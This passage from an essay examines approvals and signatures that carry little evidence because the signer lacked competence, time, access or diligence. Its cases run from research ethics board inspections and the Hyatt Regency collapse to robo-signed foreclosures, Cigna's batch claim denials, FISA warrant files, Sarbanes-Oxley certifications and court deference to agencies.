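Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024), in *Flying Blind*, looked at what American boards tell their members and applicants to consider. They collected guidance from 35 non-profit institutions, which accounted for about 40% of the submissions in an FDA database from 2018 to 2021, and searched it for words related to 15 aspects of a good trial.

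| Aspect of the trial | Institutions whose guidance mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 99% |
| Risks of the treatment | 97% |
| Randomization | 63% |
| Tools for measuring outcomes | 57% |
| Reducing bias | 53% |
| Controlling for confounders | 10% |

(Where two reviewers disagreed, the institution counted as half.)

Confounders are differences between groups, such as age, that could explain a result instead of the treatment. Guidance on what a trial would do and to whom was nearly universal, but guidance on whether its result could be trusted was much less common.

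A word search can't measure how good the guidance is. The word "procedure" was enough to count as a mention of study design, so the 99% figure means little. For bias, the reviewers searched only for "blind" and "open-label" (a trial in which everyone knows who gets which treatment), and would have missed guidance that explained the problem in other words. Some institutions have a separate committee to review scientific merit, and its instructions might not appear in the board's documents. The figures still fit with earlier interviews that Shum and colleagues cite, in which some board members said they ignored scientific merit and others said they didn't feel qualified to judge it.

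Research on board members is somewhat more reassuring. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world, 21 of which dealt with scientific expertise. Only a minority reported that boards lacked the range of expertise they needed overall, but many more described gaps in specialized or fast-moving fields, such as neuroscience and data science. Outside experts helped when boards consulted them, but little is known about how often boards do so.

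Most of these studies surveyed or interviewed people involved in the system, and those people can report only the gaps they have noticed. The seven people who approved the fake implant might well have said their board had enough expertise.

Non-scientists on these boards mostly concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority over the whole study but real authority over only part of it. This division of labour is reasonable if a scientist on the board knows the subject, but the board may still vote unanimously when none does.

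### Inspecting the boards

How well boards protect people is largely unknown. GAO cites four reviews that found no validated measure of this protection, including Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of research on American boards. In 2023 GAO reported that the two agencies that oversee boards, FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) at HHS, had not assessed whether board reviews protected people effectively. Official bodies had been recommending since 1998 that the agencies find a way to assess this.

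The agencies do inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards it oversees (many answer to both) | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Inspections completed, 2010–2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Studies examined in each inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |

FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. OHRP, whose inspectors also sit in on one or two board meetings, found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections. The percentages aren't comparable, because OHRP's figure includes lesser violations and comes from only 29 inspections. FDA restricted the work of only eight boards over the 12 years, and OHRP restricted none.

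The FDA's most common reasons for formally warning a board or restricting its work were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy paper from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that wants stricter rules, calls the FDA's inspections a "box-checking exercise." It says a board could pass one while approving unreasonably dangerous studies.

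Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government, auditors increasingly examined an organization's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. Outsiders can confirm that a procedure exists and was followed far more easily than they can judge a surgeon or a teacher. Organizations therefore produce evidence that auditors can check, and a successful audit reassures the public without necessarily showing whether the work is good.

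Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organization may keep the audit away from its real work, so that one department prepares documents while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may distort the work itself, as Nguyen later argued about transparency.

Power's argument fits the boards well. A laboratory tests a drug on mice, a company summarizes the tests in a brochure, a board reads the brochure and keeps minutes, and an inspector reads the minutes. The inspector could find every document in order even if nobody had asked whether the laboratory assigned the mice to groups at random.

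The records are still useful, despite Power's argument. In the undercover test, the first board's minutes recorded that it had accepted the FDA clearance as a reason to skip the risk assessment, which showed where its reasoning had failed. Inspectors can also look beyond the paperwork. OHRP has criticized boards for approving studies without enough information about the risks, a finding that requires someone to look at the study, but it carries out very few inspections.

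Private accreditation has a similar weakness. Some experts and officials told GAO that the main American accreditor concentrates on policies and paperwork and doesn't audit boards' meetings or decisions. A representative of the accreditor said at a government webinar that its reviewers visit institutions and look at what they do in practice (summarized in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024). In the accreditor's own survey, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had improved the protection of volunteers. But only 41% of those invited replied, and all of them worked for organizations that had chosen to seek accreditation.

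### What boards can do without judging the science

Ethics boards have achieved some things without needing to assess an experiment. Nobody needs to understand pharmacology to see what was wrong with the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a committee with one outspoken layperson might have stopped it.

Consent forms are the clearest example of something a non-scientist can check. She can tell whether a form is readable and makes clear that people may refuse, and sometimes she can spot a missing risk. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas after 22 days of fever, a rapid heartbeat and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board hadn't made sure that volunteers were told about them. Someone could have caught the omission by comparing the label with the form.

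In other cases, a board can't judge a consent form without judging the science. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range, to see which would prevent more blindness. Fewer babies in the lower group developed the eye disease, but significantly more died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the consent forms should have mentioned the possible difference in the risk of death. It then suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on which risks count as "reasonably foreseeable", and was still finalizing that guidance ten years later. Parents could give informed consent only if somebody had already made a sound judgment about what the treatment might do.

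Rules on conflicts of interest also help. A researcher can't vote on his own study, and anyone can confirm from the minutes that he left the discussion. A conflict that affects the whole board is harder to deal with. Independent boards, which depend on fees from the companies whose research they review, handled 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The FDA found serious problems in 7% of its inspections of these boards, compared with 4% overall. The difference is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that fees caused the problems.

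Boards may do much of their good before anyone submits a study. A researcher who expects awkward questions may improve her protocol or abandon a bad idea, and inspectors can't count the studies that researchers abandon this way. GAO's investigators gave up on two boards as soon as they read the boards' questions. But this effect depends on researchers believing that the board will notice a problem, and those who don't want questions can look for a less demanding board.

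A defender can also reply that the lack of evidence for boards' effectiveness isn't evidence against it. At the webinar, Luke Gelinas, who chairs boards at the commercial company Advarra, pointed out that volunteers may be harmed after an excellent review and unharmed after a terrible one. Suppose, for illustration, that each volunteer's risk of serious harm is 1% after a careful review and 2% after a careless one. In a trial with 40 volunteers, the chance that nobody is seriously harmed is then 67% after a careful review and 45% after a careless one. A trial without serious harm therefore raises the odds that its review was careful by a factor of only about 1.5. Pooling many trials would help, but the amount of harm also depends on how researchers behave and how dangerous their research is, and some boards review more dangerous research than others.

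Agreement between boards isn't a good measure either. Laura Stark, a sociologist who has observed boards, said that they may reach different decisions on the same protocol because each follows its own precedents. A board can be consistent with its past decisions and still be wrong about the science.

Gelinas proposed asking whether a board's conclusions about risks and benefits were justified by the information it had. This avoids blaming the board for bad luck, but whoever answers the question must understand the study at least as well as the board did. The webinar's moderator, the bioethicist Holly Taylor, doubted that every board has the expertise to connect a study's design with its risks and benefits.

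Mock protocols, which are invented studies with planted faults, are more promising because an assessor can count the faults a board misses without waiting for anyone to be harmed. GAO's undercover test was a small, crude version of this method, and in 2023 GAO suggested mock protocols as one way to measure boards' effectiveness. However, they would not show how many real volunteers a board protects.

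GAO also recommended that both agencies assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards. FDA calculated that visiting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the number it was doing. It decided to visit independent boards at least once every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the others. GAO lists two of its four recommendations as open and two as partly addressed, with the latest progress dating from 2024.

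The government has since reduced its capacity for this work. SACHRP, a committee of outside experts that had advised HHS since 2003, sent its own recommendations on measuring effectiveness in October 2023. Bourque and Hesse (2025) reported that its March 2025 meeting was cancelled and that the committee had apparently been disbanded. *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP* (Defino, 2025) reports that OHRP's director lost her job in that year's mass layoffs. The advocacy group Public Citizen puts the office's remaining staff at about 10, compared with about 40 at full strength. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists three active cases, none of them routine inspections, for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 17 in the same quarter of 2019.

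## Signatures on work the signer did not or could not assess

An American ethics board has to meet before it approves a risky study, but many other approvals need only one person's signature, which can take seconds. Some of these signatures, like the pump manager's, are no evidence that the work is correct. This can happen for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Why the signature carries no information | What might help |
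|---|---|
| The signer lacks the competence to judge the work | A more expert signer, or evidence that a layperson can read |
| The signer lacks the time | Fewer items, or more signers |
| The signer sees only what the applicant supplies | Independent access to the evidence |
| The signer could check the work but doesn't | A penalty for skipping the check, and an audit that would notice |

Most real failures involve more than one of these.

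### An engineer's seal on the Hyatt Regency walkways

American engineers stamp their drawings with a personal seal. In Missouri, an engineer who used his seal became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. Sealing plans that he hadn't prepared or personally supervised was a misdemeanour. The seal was therefore meant to guarantee that an identifiable, qualified engineer took responsibility for the design.

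Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., put his seal on the structural drawings for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. His employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. The drawings showed two walkways, one above the other, hanging from the lobby ceiling on the same long steel rods. Each walkway had its own connections to the rods, so the upper connections had to support only the upper walkway.

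Havens, the company making the steelwork, found this design hard to build. It proposed hanging the upper walkway from the ceiling and the lower walkway from the upper one, so the upper connections had to support both. Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. When a technician asked him about it, he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

The original connections had 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. Doubling their load reduced this to 31%. Duncan later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but Havens had believed that Duncan's drawings showed a finished design.

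The engineers had another chance to find the mistake when the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel was finished, both walkways fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

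Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' certificates and the firm's. The state's Court of Appeals upheld this in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988). Gillum had argued that he couldn't answer for drawings by another company's staff, over whom he had no authority. The court replied that the law made him responsible for the drawings, whatever the custom of the profession. It added that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they breached their duty when they approved the design.

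This case supports the use of seals. Duncan and Gillum blamed Havens, and without the seal the board might have struggled to hold anyone responsible for a connection that nobody had properly designed. The American Society of Civil Engineers was more lenient. Its conduct committee also found that the seal made the engineer responsible for the entire structural design and recommended expelling him, but the society's board decided that he was only "vicariously responsible" and suspended him for three years (ASCE, 2007).

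But the seal didn't get anyone to check the connections. The engineers were competent, their own firm's procedures called for a detailed check, and the owner had paid for another one. This may be partly because Gillum believed another company was responsible for the connections, so the threat of losing his licence gave him little reason to check them.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee says how much the borrower owes and that he knows this from the lender's records. If nobody disputes the affidavit, the judge can rule without holding a trial or hearing a witness.

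Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute throughout the working day. He checked little beyond the figures, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified that he had sworn to the contents. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

The practice came to light partly because a borrower in Maine, Nicolle Bradbury, found a volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, who questioned Stephan under oath in 2010. GMAC then halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders suspended foreclosures. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went toward helping borrowers, for example by reducing what they owed. People who had already lost their homes shared about $1.5 billion, or roughly $1,480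 each. The servicers also had to base affidavits on a real review of the records, and an independent monitor tested samples of their work.

One executive, Lorraine Brown, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. She ran DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, where staff signed other people's names on a huge scale.

The affidavits may still have been right about most borrowers. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were generally far behind on their payments. They also found a small number of foreclosures that shouldn't have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or had just agreed to a new payment plan. In the odds formula, the lenders' claims already had good odds before Stephan signed, and his signature didn't change them. A judge who relied on it could not identify the few families who should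 have kept their homes.

Stephan lacked time only because GMAC, his employer, gave him so many documents. It could have hired more signers, but it had little reason to while courts accepted the affidavits and few borrowers had a lawyer who would ask how he signed them.

### Doctors who signed insurance denials in batches

Insurance rules in many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor's signature on a denial is supposed to mean that someone with medical training considered the patient's case.

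In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna handled some of these denials. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system flagged the claim, and a doctor signed the denial in a batch without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

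Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average speed.

The system made financial sense because a proper review was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had properly reviewed each claim, the reviews would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

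Cigna replied that the story had misrepresented a simple way of speeding up payments:

- The system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews.
- It only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence.
- Patients have already had their treatment, and those who used a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't receive a bill if Cigna refuses to pay.
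- The patient's own doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, or appeal.

Cigna also said it had largely copied the process from Medicare. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for improper codes but not on medical grounds.

Cigna's figures make the system look less alarming, because most claims that went through it were paid, but they don't show what the doctors added to the decisions on the unpaid claims. No doctor needs to sign if matching codes is enough to decide a claim, but if some patients have good reasons that the codes don't capture, the doctor has to open the file to find them.

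Patients sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In the California case, the insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

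The judge was ruling on whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed all their claims for specific benefits and found that PxDx hadn't been involved in three of the six patients' denials. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Two of the six patients remain in the California case. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider group. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027.

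Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses PxDx as an example of the nominal review that Naito warned about. The essay suggests asking which forms of accountability would grow if the system were used a hundred times as much. At Cigna, signing could easily keep up with the increased use because one click covered 50 patients, but reading the patients' files could not.

### Appeals against insurance denials

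A patient can appeal a denial, which may lead to the review that the signature was supposed to guarantee. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had shown he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid, but the outside decision came seven months after the test.

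Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 95% of the denials would have stood even if every appeal had succeeded.

The health policy organization KFF publishes figures for two much larger groups. One group buys insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. The other is enrolled in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, where insurers often require approval before treatment.

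| | HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer decided | Whether to pay claims from doctors and hospitals in its network | Whether to approve care in advance |
| Requests denied | 19% | About 8% |
| Denials appealed | Under 1% | About 12% |
| Appeals that at least partly succeeded | 44% | About 81% |
| Share of all denials reversed | Under 0.5% | About 9% |

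The success rates suggest that appeals correct many mistakes, but they don't show how common mistakes are. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so the 88% of Medicare Advantage denials that patients didn't appeal may have been sounder than the ones they did. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the patient's doctor sends new information, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable. And many denials have nothing to do with medical judgment. Only about 6% of those in the HealthCare.gov plans cited a lack of medical necessity.

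Patients in Medicare Advantage may appeal more often because they are still waiting for treatment. A PxDx denial usually leaves a bill of a few hundred dollars, which many people will pay to avoid the paperwork. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that an insurer could reasonably "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal". The patients' lawsuit accuses Cigna of relying on this, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna health giant accused of improperly rejecting thousands of patient claims*, but Cigna disputes it.

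An appeal also requires someone who knows they have been harmed. Van Terheyden knew his insurer had refused to pay, and as a doctor he could tell the stated reason made little sense. Nobody appeals when an insurer wrongly pays for a useless test.

### Secret warrants and the FBI's files

The judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide, one application at a time, whether the FBI may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. A judge's signature is meant to guarantee that someone outside the FBI found probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe the suspicion is true.

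The judge can question the government's lawyers but hears from nobody on the other side, because the target doesn't know about the application. A defendant in an ordinary criminal case may later challenge a search warrant, but targets of these secret orders usually never get that chance. The judge therefore relies on the government's assurance that the facts are right.

More signatures inside the FBI support that assurance. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications, and the following year the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures. The agent in charge of a case must collect a document to support every factual statement in the application and then sign a form. A supervisor reviews the file and signs as well. FBI headquarters and the Justice Department also approve the application.

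An investigation of applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made the weakness of these checks public. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in them, as WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* recounts. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had altered an email to deny that Page had been a source for another agency, and the agent who swore to the last application relied on it. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 and received probation. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least two of the four applications.

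The Inspector General examined 29 other applications to find out whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, according to a summary by the legal news site Lawfare.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gave the full results for the 29 applications. The department had told the court about 209 errors in them and considered four of those errors material. In another 209 places, the file lacked a supporting document that the FBI later found elsewhere. At least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications made over five years had a missing, destroyed or incomplete file. FBI policy required supervisors to certify that they had reviewed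 the files, but the files generally contained no evidence of how thoroughly they had done so.

A separate analysis in Lawfare warned against reading too much into these numbers. It distinguished technical errors from mistakes that would lead a judge to approve surveillance without probable cause, and argued that the audit had found flaws in a safeguard, not proof that the FBI had misled the court on anything important. The small number of material errors supports this view. However, the Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, decided which errors were material. The Inspector General did not judge how important the errors were.

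A complete file wouldn't have solved the problem either. The Woods Procedures check whether a document supports each statement in the application, but the document may be wrong, and the file won't show what the application left out. In the Page case, the FBI had omitted facts that weakened its argument. A judge reading such an application is in the same position as an ethics board reading a drug company's brochure.

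The judge was competent to assess probable cause but lacked access to the evidence. The supervisors had that access but often seem not to have used it properly. Auditors with access to the FBI's records found the errors by comparing the applications with the files. The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to all ten of the audit's recommendations and had done enough to close five of them by the time the audit report was published.

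### Executives who certify company accounts

The chief executive of a large company usually has full access to its records, but she can't read them all and may not be trained in accounting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

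It isn't clear how much investors learned from these signatures. In the summer of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Chang and colleagues (2006) found that share prices rose at companies that certified. But *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no market reaction to companies that certified on time or to those that didn't. That may be because investors already knew which companies to trust.

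The Act had a more visible effect inside companies, where many executives began to ask their subordinates for certificates of their own, a practice called sub-certification. The chief executive relies on a statement from the finance chief, who collects statements from division heads, who collect them from the accountants at each factory.

A chief executive can't tell whether a warehouse in Ohio really contains the stock in its accounts, but the accountant there can walk in and look. Asking her to confirm the stock in writing can make the executive's otherwise empty signature useful. It also forces an accountant who knows about a problem to either report it or sign a false statement, when she might otherwise have said nothing.

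Everyone above the first signer may sign only because she did. Five signatures then provide no more evidence than one, just as the guru's followers in Goldman's example add no evidence by agreeing with the guru. A chain of signatures can also protect the people at the top, who can say that they relied on their subordinates' certificates. It is least useful when the people who know the truth are taking part in a fraud.

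HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of hospitals and clinics, overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. One of them, Weston Smith, testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts in August 2002, just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, and was ready to resign. He eventually signed, but in March 2003 he went to federal prosecutors. His certificate misled investors, but having to sign it may have helped expose the fraud.

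HealthSouth's founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. All five former finance chiefs testified that he had known about the fraud. His lawyers said that the finance chiefs had deceived him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 charges. Four years later, in a shareholder lawsuit, which had a lower standard of proof, a judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

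Claiming ignorance doesn't always work. Bernard Ebbers, who left as WorldCom's chief executive before the Act passed, told his jury in 2005 that he didn't understand accounting, and it convicted him of fraud anyway. But to convict someone of signing a false certificate, prosecutors have to prove that the signer knew it was false. The law can therefore punish a liar, but it gives an honest executive little reason to look for errors, and a dishonest one a reason to leave no trace of what he learned. Under Missouri's rule for engineers, by contrast, Gillum had to answer for Duncan's mistakes whether or not he knew about them.

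Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley comes closer to the Missouri rule. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief may have to return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC hadn't accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. An executive who can lose money this way has a reason to check the figures, or to pay someone who can.

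## How courts review technical decisions they are not expert in

Judges often have to uphold or overturn technical decisions that they could not have made themselves. They have to publish their reasons, and American judges have argued in print for half a century about how much of the science they need to understand.

### Bazelon and Leventhal on lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The law let the agency restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large doses and that it can enter the body from the air. But people also take in lead from food and old paint, so it was hard to tell how much harm car exhaust did.

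Manufacturers of lead additives sued, and in December 1974 a federal appeals panel struck down the rule by two votes to one. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the law required the EPA to show that exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard. All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

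Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal disagreed about how courts should review technical decisions. Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He thought they would make plausible but simplistic judgments about which studies to believe, and that judges with opposing views would reach opposing answers. He wanted courts to insist instead on a sound procedure that produces a reasoned decision scientists and the public can scrutinize. He expected good procedure to prevent many errors before anyone went to court.

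The case gives some support to his worry. Judges who had studied the same record of more than 10,000 pages split almost evenly, though they also disagreed about what the law required. Even Judge Skelly Wright's majority opinion contains a doubtful scientific claim. Wright defended the EPA's preference for studies that had found high lead levels. Citing a textbook, he argued that uncontrolled variables may hide a real effect but are much less likely to produce a false one. That isn't a safe rule, because families beside busy roads may also live in older houses with lead paint, which would make the traffic look more harmful than it is.

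Leventhal replied that judges can't review a decision "in a vacuum of understanding." Congress gives agencies broad powers on the assumption that courts will check that the agencies use them rationally. If judges look only at the procedure, the public will think a court has confirmed that the decision was reasonable when no judge has considered the question. "Better no judicial review at all than a charade," he wrote. Judges already learn enough technology to decide patent cases. Reviewing an agency is less demanding because they need only background knowledge and must uphold any rational decision, even one they disagree with.

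A judge who has learned a little may not know what she has missed, which is a problem for Leventhal's view. He agreed that the first panel had gone too far by substituting its own scientific judgment for the EPA's. He blamed this on confusion about the judges' role, not on incompetence, but that distinction doesn't help a litigant who loses because a judge misread a study.

Wright, writing for the majority, took a position close to Leventhal's. In his view, judges should study the evidence closely, then "take a step back" and ask only whether the agency's decision was rational.

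His treatment of one study shows how much a judge without scientific training can assess. The manufacturers relied on a comparison of seven cities that had found no link between lead in the air and in people's blood. New Yorkers, for example, had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians, although New York's air contained somewhat more. The EPA answered that diets differ from city to city. Within each metropolitan area, where diets were probably more alike, people in the centre breathed more lead and had more of it in their blood than people in the suburbs. A judge who isn't an epidemiologist can follow this argument and would notice if the agency had no answer, but she is much less likely to notice a problem that neither side has raised.

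Wright also wrote that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision. The court's approval was therefore only weak evidence that the EPA was right. Suppose that 90% of an agency's decisions are sound, and that judges uphold 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. Being upheld then raises the chance that a decision is sound from 90% to about 91%.

The EPA's decision turned out well. The law professor Thomas McGarity calls the removal of lead from petrol a striking example of the virtues of modern environmental regulation. But he also describes how MTBE, an additive that helped refiners replace lead, polluted groundwater across the country even though the EPA had ample authority to prevent it.

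### What the Supreme Court changed

Bazelon soon applied his approach to the nuclear licensing agency's rule on how to count the environmental effects of power plants' waste. The agency had published its staff's study in advance, taken comments from more than 40 people and organizations, and held a two-day hearing, but it hadn't let opponents cross-examine witnesses. Bazelon's court found the testimony on waste disposal too thin and sent the rule back because the agency's procedures were not adequate to air the issues.

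The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling. Justice William Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, wrote that courts generally can't require more procedure than Congress has. He gave three reasons:

1. Agencies couldn't predict which procedures a court would later consider best, so they would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time.
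2. Courts would be judging the choice of procedure with hindsight, from the record it produced, when the agency had to choose beforehand.
3. More procedure doesn't automatically produce a better record.

The third reason is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to replace verification with procedure. Bazelon's method still required him to examine the substance, because he had to assess the testimony before he could call the procedures inadequate.

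*Vermont Yankee* stopped judges from requiring agencies to follow procedures beyond the legal minimum, though agencies could still choose to offer opponents more. Judges still had to decide whether the evidence supported the rule, and Rehnquist sent the case back for that purpose, but the ruling didn't establish that they were good at science.

The dispute over nuclear waste returned to the Supreme Court five years later. By then the agency's rule assumed that no waste would escape from a sealed repository. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous court that this assumption was within the bounds of reason. The agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", she wrote, and a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential."

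The rule is uncomfortable because judges defer most when the experts are least certain and when an error may take centuries to surface. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to test the assumption.

However, O'Connor had reasons for deferring to the agency beyond its scientific expertise. The agency had disclosed how water might get into the repository, for example through a geological fault or a meteor strike, and had explained why it thought this unlikely. It had balanced its optimism by assuming that all the radioactive gases would escape before the site was sealed. It was using the figure only to decide whether to license individual plants, not to choose a place to bury the waste. Nobody seriously disputed its view that a leak-free repository was more likely than not.

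Later the same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the court ruled against a different agency. Regulators had dropped a requirement for cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts because they doubted that the belts would do much good. They hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The justices could tell, without knowing how an airbag works, that the regulators had skipped an obvious option.

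The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a different kind of deference. Herring fishermen objected to paying up to $710 a day for observers that regulators required on their boats. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, even when its language is technical.

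In the same ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the statute on judicial review still requires judges to defer to agencies on factual findings and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it again told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental assessments. If *Ethyl* came up today, judges would decide for themselves whether "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm, which the 1976 court left largely to the EPA, but they would still defer on how much lead people absorb from the air. The two questions can be hard to separate, since someone also has to decide how much risk counts as significant.

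### Directors who approve a merger

Courts are even more reluctant to second-guess company directors. Under the business judgment rule, American judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's interests. A director who meets these conditions is not personally liable for the losses, even if the decision was disastrous.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned what counts as an informed board decision. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. He called a board meeting at a day's notice without telling most of the directors what it was about. The board approved the sale after a meeting of about two hours, including a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. He signed the agreement that evening, though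 neither he nor any other director had read it.

The directors were capable people. Four ran other companies, and another had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. But none was an investment banker or financial analyst, and none asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at the $55 price. He had based it on how much a buyer could borrow and repay from Trans Union's own cash, rather than on what the company was worth. The finance chief told the board that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, but no director asked him why or asked to see his study.

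Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had failed to gather readily available information. It made this ruling without first deciding that the price was too low, and it left a lower court to work out the fair value. A procedural duty to gather information can improve a decision. In this case, the answer to a simple question would have shown that the figure was weak. The pump manager could likewise ask her agent where it got the load on the shaft, and then ask an engineer whether that was the right load to use.

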